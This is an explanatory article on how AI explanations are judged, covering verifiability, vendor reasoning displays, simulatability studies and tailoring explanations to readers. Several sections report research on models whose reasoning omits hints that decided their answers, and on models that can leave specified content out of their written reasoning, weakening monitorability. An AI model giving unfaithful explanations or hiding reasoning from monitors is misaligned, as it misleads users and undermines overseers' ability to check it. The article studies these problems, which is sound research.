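*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps a person verify the answer. If a program draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check the path by tracing it, however the program found it. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted source can confirm that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. People also solve problems by intuition and work out the argument afterwards. That argument can be sound even though it is unfaithful to how they found the answer.

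The red eye can be this kind of evidence for a bird watcher who has the photograph and knows which species have red eyes. A loan decision is harder to verify because the officer can check that the applicant missed two payments, but not that the applicant would fail to repay in the future. Fok and Weld accept that most decisions are hard to verify, whatever the explanation. Even in the maze, showing that one path runs into a wall does not prove that there is no other way out.

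Legal reasons can also be checked against other cases. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that giving a reason usually means invoking a rule broader than the case at hand. A bank that refuses someone over two missed payments implies that it treats other applicants the same way, and an auditor could look for exceptions. But when software generates a reason, nothing makes it apply the same rule to the next applicant.

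So a justification can be enough for someone who wants to know whether an answer is right, but not for an applicant who suspects that the bank counted somebody else's missed payment. Fok and Weld limit their argument to isolated decisions and grant that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

### What users of language models see

By 2026, a language model's answer can come with several kinds of explanation. Suppose the loan officer gives a chatbot an application and asks whether to approve it.

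| What the officer may see | How the software produces it | What it can claim to report |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with reasons | The model writes both in one reply | Grounds for the answer |
| A reasoning trace | The model writes it before the answer, then continues from it | Text that may have influenced the answer |
| A summary of the trace | A summariser shortens the trace | The main points of the trace |
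| A justification requested afterwards | The model reads the conversation and writes a new reply | Grounds for an answer it has already given |
| Cited sources | A search tool finds documents, and the model writes with them in its input | What a document contains, which the officer can check |

In the first case, the order of the decision and the reasons matters because each piece of text that a language model writes depends on the text before it. If the model writes "refuse" first, it then writes reasons to fit, as Park and colleagues' system did. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the decision. But the decision need not depend on them, because the model, unlike Camburu and colleagues' second network, still has the application in its input.

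The same applies to a *reasoning trace*, the text that a language model writes before its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes how a trace can read like a logical derivation and give a valid path to the solution, but leave out factors that affected the answer. Models can also ignore details in the text they just wrote.

A summary leaves out anything the trace omits and can leave out more. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of documentation for software developers, includes a sample response to a question about the capital of France. The summary mentions adding "just a hint" of Paris's charm, but the answer is only that the capital is Paris. A reader can't tell from the sample whether the model dropped the idea later in the trace or never acted on it.

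A justification written on request is a *post-hoc explanation*, meaning one produced after the output is fixed. It can come from a different model than the one that gave the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to generate arguments for DeepSeek R1's answers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a study of what makes people trust AI. Half of the answers each participant saw were wrong.

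A model that justifies its own decision may no longer have its reasoning trace. In OpenAI's example of a conversation with several steps, the software keeps the messages but discards the reasoning after each step. If the officer then asks "Why?", the model has only the conversation, which the officer can also read, and must reconstruct its reasoning. MYCIN, by contrast, answered from a stored record of its steps. OpenAI does recommend keeping the reasoning when a model calls outside functions, and in Anthropic's *migration guide*, developers send reasoning blocks back unchanged when they continue with the same model.

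Citations are the easiest of these for the officer to check. If the reply cites the bank's lending policy for a rule about missed payments, the officer can open the policy and look for the rule. The citation doesn't show that the answer came from the policy, since the model could have written the same answer without it. This hardly matters if the policy settles the question, but it matters more if the officer wants to know whether the chatbot will apply the policy next time.

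### What OpenAI and Anthropic display

According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, which covers GPT-5.5, the company does not expose the model's raw reasoning. Developers get a summary only if they request one. They can see how much hidden reasoning the model produced, and they pay for it. In one sample reply, hidden reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 *tokens* (pieces of text) that the model produced.

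Anthropic also hides the reasoning text by default on Claude 5 and later models, though developers can choose to receive a summary. On Claude Fable 5.2, developers can't turn the reasoning off, and the model decides how much to do, according to Anthropic's documentation. During a long task, Claude can also write short notes about what it has found and what it will do next. Anthropic's *Prompting per Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide in Italian, says that these notes are empty by default and that users may see an agent stay silent for minutes. A trial setting makes the notes visible.

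These rules apply to companies that build products on the models. If the bank builds its chatbot on Claude, its app receives no reasoning text unless the bank requests it. The bank then decides whether to show any of it to the officer or the applicant. In their own products, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the reasoning, according to Palod and colleagues.

The explanations a product shows can also change. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a user reported that the company's coding tool had stopped displaying summaries on 9 July 2026, although developers could still get them through the paid programming interface.

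Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its full trace. Palod and colleagues did this with DeepSeek R1, and a participant in another forum thread, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, notes that users can also do so with OpenAI's gpt-oss. A bank that ran such a model itself could keep the trace for every refusal, so a reviewer could at least compare the letter with what the model wrote before it decided.

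## Whether a model's own explanation predicts its behaviour

A reviewer can check whether a refusal letter agrees with the model's reasoning trace, but even if they agree, they may both be wrong about why the model refused. An explanation of the bank's formula can be checked with arithmetic. Researchers can't do this for a language model, so they test whether its explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with a slightly different application, as a faithful explanation should.

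### Can penguins fly?

Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. Anyone who believes the explanation will expect the model to give the same answer for penguins, and can check by asking. If it does, the explanation was accurate about the model, although wrong about birds. If the model answers that penguins can't fly, the explanation misrepresented how it handles such questions.

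*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets someone predict the model's output on related inputs. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use the eagle example to introduce a way to measure it for explanations in ordinary language. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual simulatability from *forward simulation*, in which people predict the output for the same input the explanation is about. Forward simulation can be too easy because the explanation may reveal the output, which is probably why people who read InterroLang's justifications guessed its labels so well.

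The measurement takes four steps:

1. The model answers a yes/no question and explains its answer.
2. Other language models write ten related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People read the explanation and decide which answer it implies for each question. They drop the questions for which it implies none.
4. The researchers put the remaining questions to the model and compare its answers with the expected ones.

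*Precision* is the share of the questions an explanation settles that the model answers as expected. If an explanation settles eight of ten questions and the model answers six of those eight as expected, precision is 6/8, or 75 percent. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the settled questions, so it is higher when an explanation covers more varied cases. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork".

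A true explanation can fail to predict a model's other answers. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find.

On general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues call this low, because random guessing would get half of such questions right. Precision was about the same whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the answer. To check the method, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

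They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, practically zero, although different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour any more predictable.

Deciding what an explanation implies takes some judgment. After a model compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans, some people thought its explanation also settled whether turtles outlive sharks. Others pointed out that it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

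### What the explanation adds

Precision doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because people can make some correct predictions without it. For example, someone who knows only that the bank's chatbot refused an applicant can guess that it would also refuse a similar applicant with slightly more debt. A measure of an explanation's usefulness should therefore count only the predictions that the explanation improves.

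Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with the *normalised simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose someone predicts the chatbot's decisions on 100 altered applications. They get 70 right when they know only the original application and its result, and 79 right after also reading the explanation. The NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30 percent of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanation made the predictions worse.

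### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families with 7,000 pairs of cases. Six of the seven datasets were tables of people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon quit. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The altered case in each pair was another real row of the table that differed from the original in at most two columns. Earlier studies had often made up the altered inputs, which could produce medically impossible patients. Five language models, four of them among the 18, made the predictions, and the researchers averaged their results.

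The explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, and small models had both the lowest and highest scores. The table shows six of the 18 models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Misled all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
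| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Even with an explanation, nearly one in five predictions was wrong for the best models. Some error is unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. But the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached an NSG of 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B, so inconsistency accounts for only a small part of the error.

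The gain also depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over all the models, NSG was 42.8 percent for predicting diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader relying on the stated principle would have predicted that the car would drive on, and the explanation gave no sign that gender mattered.

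### Would another model's explanation do as well?

A sensible explanation could help a predictor even if whoever wrote it had no special knowledge of the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. In a summary of the work, they add that this knowledge might come from a model observing its own reasoning, or simply from learning facts about its own behaviour in training.

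The models' own explanations have a real but small advantage over the substitutes. For the Qwen 3 family, their own explanations had an NSG of 34.2 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for the substitutes. In every family, the substitutes achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain from the models' own explanations. An experienced loan officer who saw only the application and the refusal might therefore write a letter that is almost as useful for predicting the chatbot's next decision as the chatbot's own letter.

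Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to assume that a changed input would change the answer. The predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 18 percent after reading the explanation. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

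### When people do the predicting

The predictors in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) instead had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers. Each person saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Some follow-ups edited the original question by replacing a word, changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact. Language models wrote others from scratch.

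| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

With 700 predictions in each condition, the gain is 14 more correct answers. Confidence rose far more than accuracy. No group reconsidered the questions without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from considering the same question twice. The paper concludes that explanations help people understand the model, but an improvement of two percentage points among 28 people is weak support for that.

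The participants' comments show that explanations helped most when the follow-up question depended on something the explanation stated, such as the existence of a national programme of free school lunches. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant to the follow-up question. One participant predicted the model's answer correctly, then read an explanation which said that being a mail carrier is less dangerous than some other jobs. The participant concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed to a wrong prediction.

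Language models used in place of people gained much more, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. When a model and people answered the same questions, their predictions matched only about 60 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the people in that study were judging what an explanation implied, which is a narrower task. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with language models may therefore overstate how much an applicant or a loan officer would learn from the same explanations.

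### Summaries, medical suggestions and smallest changes

A yes-or-no prediction is easier to score than a prediction of a whole paragraph. If a model explains that it puts important names into its summaries, a reader can expect names in the next summary but can't predict its wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped people predict the summaries but worked much less well for the medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test is better suited to tasks that depend on skill than to tasks that depend on knowledge.

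Even a faithful explanation can leave out knowledge a reader needs to predict a model's other answers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights as two grams and one gram. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also has to know what weight it would give for the bill.

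A refused applicant may prefer to ask the model directly what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked language models to alter an input enough to change their own prediction. The models usually succeeded, but made much larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually made one too small to change the prediction.

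Both mistakes would hurt the bank's applicant, who pays 14,000 a year on debts and needs an income of about 69,000 to pass. Advice to earn 200,000 would be correct but discouraging, while advice to earn 45,000 would sound achievable but bring the score only to about 34. The bank's software can find the real threshold by rerunning the formula, and could do the same with a language model, so an applicant should not have to rely on the model's own estimate of the threshold.

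### Hints that went unmentioned

In another kind of experiment, researchers add something to the input that could change the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. They ask a question normally, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint caused the change, and a complete explanation should mention it.

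Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made this method well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote reasoning that supported that answer, almost never mentioning the pattern.

Reasoning models write a long trace before answering, but a user who reads all of it may still not learn what decided the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this with several kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent.

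The test stops working if models ignore the hints. According to Mayne and colleagues, models began to do this reliably with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that ignores hints is better than one that is easily swayed, but it provides no cases in which to check its explanations. Those explanations may be just as incomplete about other influences.

Some later models still follow hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested two Qwen models, one small and one large. In one test, users asked for a moral judgment of someone's behaviour and added their own opinion. In the other, an exam question came with a planted hint. The researchers then asked the model why it had given its answer. They also trained both models on thousands of explanations that experiments supported, none of which came from these two tests.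 The figures show how often the model gave the hint as a reason:

| | Opinion changed the answer | Opinion made no difference | Exam hint changed the answer | Exam hint made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Small model, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Large model | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Large model, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |

Before training, both models' explanations usually left out a hint that had decided the answer. After training, the small model cited the hint as the reason for its answer about equally often whether or not it had mattered, so its more frequent admissions didn't help readers tell when the hint had decided the answer. The large model learned to distinguish the two cases somewhat, but it also cited the hint as the reason in about 30 percent of the cases where the hint had made no difference.

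### Behaviour that nobody planted

Hints are a narrow test because the researchers already know the cause. Karvonen and colleagues mainly wanted to explain odd behaviour in real conversations with chatbots. They ran a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts. Another language model looked for something unexpected in the replies, proposed causes and edited the prompt to test them. A third model judged whether the results supported the explanation.

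In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code. The function `randomNum(max, min)` multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigating model renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of the arithmetic.

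These experiments produced thousands of questions of the form "Would this edit change the behaviour?", with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used them to test the explanations that two Qwen models gave for their own behaviour. Five other language models tried to predict the effect of an edit, first from the conversation alone and then with the explanation as well. Before the Qwen models were trained, their explanations did not help the predictors. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

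This contrasts with the positive result from Mayne and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks differed. They studied ordinary decisions about people described by a few facts, where sensible reasons are often the real ones. Karvonen and colleagues chose cases in which the model behaved strangely. Those are the cases where users most need an explanation and where a sensible-sounding one is most likely to be wrong.

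Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no to "Would this edit change your answer?" Both Qwen models improved, even on types of conversation the training had not covered. They predicted their own behaviour about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, predicted it from reading the same conversations.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two small models on identical data about one of them, and the other model predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The result was the same when they swapped the roles. Other researchers had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a hint experiment, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Any useful knowledge models have of their own reasons has been hard to detect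 consistently.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) makes prediction a training goal by scoring an explanation on how well an outsider can use it to predict the model's behaviour. This can reward an accurate account of a bad rule. If a model refused every request containing the word "bomb" and no others, an explanation stating that rule would score well, and users would know when to expect a pointless refusal.

### Useful on average, silent about one cause

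An explanation can help people predict many of a model's decisions and still omit the cause of a particular one. Suppose the bank's chatbot usually decides by income, debts and missed payments, and explains this correctly. But it also refuses anyone whose file contains the remark "seemed nervous", and its explanations never mention this.

A tester alters 100 applications, changing only the finances in 90 and adding or removing the remark in the other 10. The decision changes in each of those 10.

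| Change | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finances (90) | 63 | 81 |
| Remark (10) | 5 | 0 |
| Total (100) | 68 | 81 |

The NSG is (0.81 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 41 percent, which is higher than for any of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested. Yet a reader who trusts the explanation expects the remark to have no effect, so every prediction they make about it is wrong. The tester would not have found this problem by altering only the finances. An applicant who was refused because of the remark would have no reason to ask about it.

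Real tests have the same limitation. Mayne and colleagues changed columns in a table, so they could detect when an explanation left out the effect of those columns, but not when it left out the effect of the order of the facts or of a comment elsewhere in the prompt. They warn that NSG, as an average, may not be enough where a single failure could do serious harm.

The order of a list can decide a model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues found a prompt that asked a small reasoning model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies. Popularity may have played a part, but the trace left out the show's position, which mattered more.

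The unmentioned hints fit the same pattern. A trace may describe the relevant facts and reasoning steps accurately enough to predict most other answers, yet omit a hint that decided between two options the facts left open. Such an explanation can tell an applicant something about what the bank generally looks for, but an applicant who suspects an improper reason needs a test of that reason, such as running the same application without the remark.

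### Reasoning that is never written down

Models may also reach an answer without writing out the steps. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems this way. The researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve with no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take about 6 minutes.

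AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

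Assessing a loan application differs from solving a mathematics problem, but an officer can often assess a simple application in well under 40 minutes. A model that can do that much work without writing may not need its trace to decide on a loan. The trace could still be accurate, and prediction tests can still check it, because they compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, whether or not the written steps caused the answer. But if the model can decide without a trace, the existence of one is weaker evidence that the model followed it.

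Some researchers are trying to read what a model computes but does not write down. As a model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. One kind of tool is a second model that has learned to describe these numbers in ordinary language. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's workings has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic monitors its deployed models with tools based on such translations, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

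Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations, including one that describes them in free text. None helped a language model predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the free-text tool explicitly connected them in only 0.6 percent of the checked cases where the edit had an effect. For Gemma's coding mistake, that would be like reporting that the model was processing the word "max" and a range of numbers, but not that the word had caused the error.

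The same kinds of tools had helped find faults that researchers had deliberately trained into models, perhaps because such a fault shows up as a topic unrelated to the conversation. They may also help with questions that editing a prompt cannot answer. For now they are tools for developers. A loan officer could read the sentences they produce, but would need access to the model's activations to generate them and other evidence to know whether to believe them.

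## Fitting the explanation to the person

How useful an explanation is depends on the reader's goal, what they already know, what they can change and how much they are willing to read. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) cites a list of five goals people have when they seek explanations: finding a model's faults, judging what it can do, using it to make a decision, changing or contesting a result, and checking that the system meets legal and ethical standards.

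### One refusal, three readers

A loan applicant scored 30 but needed 50 for approval. The applicant, the loan officer and an outside auditor may all want to know why, but they need different answers.

| | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get a loan, or correct a mistake | Decide whether to let the refusal stand | Check that the bank treats people lawfully and consistently |
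| Knows | Their own finances | The bank's lending policy | Statistics and lending law |
| Can change | Income, debts or a wrong record | This decision | The bank's rules, by reporting a problem |
| Will read | A page | A few lines per case | A long file |
| Useful content | The bank counted two missed payments. An income of 60,000 with debt payments of 6,000 a year would pass. | The score is 20 points short. If one missed payment is an error, it rises only to 38. The formula ignores savings. | The formula, the stored inputs, the method for choosing reasons, and refusal rates by group |

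The advice given to the applicant is correct, since 40 + 30 − 16 − 4 = 50. It would be little help to the auditor, who needs to know whether other people with the same figures got the same result. Few applicants would find what they need in the auditor's file, although it is all there.

People in the same role can have different goals. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal instead of reapplying needs the dates of the missed payments and the names of the lenders who reported them.

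### Contrastive, selected and social

Miller's 2019 survey found that people's everyday explanations are contrastive, selected and social. They are contrastive because they explain why one thing happened rather than another. The alternative is usually unstated, so it is easy to answer the wrong question. Kass and Finin (1988), in *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, illustrate this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest visiting him in prison asked why he robbed banks, and Sutton said that was where the money was. The priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else.

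The same misunderstanding can happen at a bank. A loan officer who asks why the software refused an applicant may want to know why it didn't offer a smaller loan instead. No list of attributions can answer that, because the formula doesn't consider the size of the loan.

When people explain an event, they mention only one or two of its many causes. According to Miller, they tend to pick causes that are unusual or that somebody could have controlled. A refusal letter has to be selective too, because applicants are unlikely to finish one that lists every cause. But a letter that mentions only the missed payments would mislead the applicant, just as the explanation that left out the family's home did in Arunkumar's study.

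A reasonable test for such omissions is whether the reader would act differently if they knew the missing fact. By this test, the bank can leave out the exact weight it gives to income, but it has to mention that the applicant's income and debts would still lead to a refusal. The bank also has an interest in which facts it includes, because a letter about missed payments puts the blame on the applicant.

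Explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another and adjusts it to what they think the other already knows. Mueller and colleagues point out that explaining something a person already understands may mislead them by wrongly signaling that they don't understand it. For example, a loan officer who keeps getting a definition of "debt ratio" may start to wonder whether the software uses an unusual one.

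### Rating the user from 1 to 10

A *user model* is a system's set of assumptions about the person it addresses. Kass and Finin point out that every system has one, if only because its designers assumed something about its users. If a system's letters use the term "debt ratio" without defining it, the designers assumed that readers know the term. One set of assumptions is enough if all the readers are alike.

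When users differ, designers can sort them into a few types, or *stereotypes*, and prepare explanations for each. Clancey's teaching program GUIDON, which used MYCIN's medical rules, had four: beginner, advanced, practitioner and expert. The system only has to know a person's type, but the explanation won't suit someone who differs from others of that type. An accountant who applies for a loan would get the standard applicant's letter, although they could easily follow the formula used to make the decision. Kass and Finin add that writing a separate model for each type is tedious and error-prone.

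Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, used a finer scale in a prototype that explained medical causes. The developers gave each concept one score for complexity and another for importance. The program then worked as follows:

1. The user rates their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program adds 2 to get an upper limit on complexity.
2. The user asks how one thing causes another, and the program finds the chain of causes between them.
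3. It keeps both ends of the chain, along with every concept whose complexity lies between the user's rating and the upper limit.
4. It also keeps any concept whose importance is at least 2 points above the user's rating, however simple the concept is.
5. It links the remaining concepts directly, skipping the ones it dropped.
6. If the user asks for more detail, it raises the upper limit by another 2 points.

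In their example, the user asks how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones.

| Setting | Steps the program gives between the glands and the stones |
|---|---|
| Expertise 3 | High blood calcium |
| Expertise 3, more detail | Bone breakdown, high blood calcium, high urinary calcium |
| Expertise 6 | Activity of bone-dissolving cells, bone breakdown, high blood calcium, high urinary calcium |

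High blood calcium has a complexity of 3, which would be too simple for a user at level 6, but it stays in because its importance is 8. For a user at level 7, the same rules would drop it, even though it is the step a doctor can check with a blood test. So a small error in a user's self-rating can remove a central part of the explanation.

A single number also can't describe someone who knows a lot about kidneys and little about hormones. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested separate ratings for different topics but did not build them, and they report no test with users.

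### Inferring knowledge from the conversation

Asking people what they know takes time, and Kass and Finin warn that people are often wrong about it. They propose that a system instead build its user model by "eavesdropping" on its own conversation with the user. If an applicant types "Does my debt ratio include my student loan?", the bank's software can infer that they know the term "debt ratio" and stop defining it.

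Wallis and Shortliffe had suggested two further rules of this kind. A user who is familiar with one topic probably knows related ones, and if a user asks about something the program had marked as known, the program should correct its model of that user before answering. This method needs enough conversation to draw conclusions from, and it fails when people use words they don't understand. If the applicant copied "debt ratio" from the refusal letter, the software would stop defining the term for someone who needs the definition. Silence is also ambiguous, since a person who asks nothing may or may not have understood the explanation.

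What people already know affects the kind of explanation they need as well as the amount of detail. Kass and Finin cite Cécile Paris, who compared encyclopedias for children and adults and found that texts for novices tend to describe how a thing works, while texts for knowledgeable readers describe its parts and properties.

### Follow-up questions and user profiles

Another approach is to assume less about the person and let them ask questions. The designers of the Explainable Expert System planned for follow-up questions partly because no user model is reliable enough to make the first answer right every time. This approach requires almost no initial information about the person, but it doesn't help people who don't know what to ask. For example, an applicant who doesn't know that missed payments on a joint account can count against both holders won't ask whose payments they were.

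With a language model, the bank can combine these methods by putting a *user profile* in the prompt. The software first computes the facts, such as the score and the changes that would lead to approval. It then adds a description of the reader, such as a first-time borrower who wants to reapply and prefers short letters. The description can come from a form, the bank's records or earlier messages. Finally, the software instructs the model to explain the facts to that person.

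A profile can cover far more than a rating from 1 to 10, but its effects are harder to trace. Anyone can work out why Wallis and Shortliffe's program dropped a step, but not why a language model did. If the profile describes the applicant as a 68-year-old pensioner, the model might leave out the advice about earning more, although the applicant may be planning to go back to work. The applicant sees only their own letter, so they can't tell that someone else would have received more advice.

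The bank can limit the damage by choosing the facts before it adds the profile, so that the profile affects only their wording and order. It can then check the finished letter against the list of facts.

### Lay users who chose their own questions

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better when they can choose what to ask. They recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 107, most of whom rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or lower. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

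Participants first guessed the incomes of ten people without help. They then studied ten similar people one at a time. For each, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and its explanations, and predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they returned to the original ten and predicted the model's output for each.

One group received all the explanations at once in a report. The other could get the same explanations in a chat window by clicking on preset questions, but could not type their own. The two groups' first guesses were about equally good, but the chat group did better in the final test (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the chat group would beat a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

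That is a moderate effect on a strict measure of understanding. The groups did not differ significantly on the altered cases during the learning phase, in how well they thought they understood the model, or in their confidence.

The researchers excluded nearly half of the people they recruited, for reasons such as not finishing or failing attention checks. They also excluded people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random input added as a trap that had no effect on the predictions. Some of those people may have been paying attention but misunderstood the model, so the result applies to attentive users who avoided this mistake.

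Mindlin and colleagues then compared the questions asked by the 15 people with the best final scores in the chat group and the 15 with the worst:

| | Best scores | Worst scores |
|---|---|---|
| Usual first question | Which inputs matter most? | More often, what happens if one input changes? |
| Number of questions | More | Fewer |
| Questions about single inputs | Many what-if questions, and somewhat more about the range of values in the data | Fewer |
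| Order | Varied, mixing several kinds of explanation | Short and direct |

In the chat group, people who asked more about single inputs tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51). This may be because more motivated people both ask more questions and learn more, so the correlation doesn't show that a system should guide everyone from an overview to the details. Researchers would have to assign the order at random to find out whether it matters.

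The subject also had to suit the participants. In a trial run, 80 computer science students worked with diabetes data. Some looked up the medical terms online or guessed, and they found it hard to remember numerical thresholds. The researchers switched to income data because its categories are easier to understand. The benefit of choosing questions may therefore be smaller when users don't know the subject.

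### A human expert behind the chat window

The 120 participants in Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiment looked at explanations of image classifiers, such as a heat map showing which parts of a photograph had led to the label "Siamese cat". Half of them then discussed an example with what they believed was an AI system. They could type any question they liked, and human experts wrote the answers. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the explanation on their own.

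Before and after this, participants saw three classifiers that had given the same labels to the same five images. They had to use the explanations to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. The most accurate classifier usually relied on several distinctive features of the animal and ignored the background.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, replaced the hidden experts with a version of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that can also read images. They trained it further on conversations it had generated itself, after a filter removed answers that looked false. Of 60 new participants, 20 talked to this system, 20 talked to the original LLaVA-1.5 and 20 read on their own. The table averages the results over the types of explanation. The later experiment included harder types, so its scores start lower.

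| | Right classifier, before | Right classifier, after | Trust, before (1 to 7) | Trust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: human expert | 60% | 72.5% | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 2023: reading alone | 59% | 59.5% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
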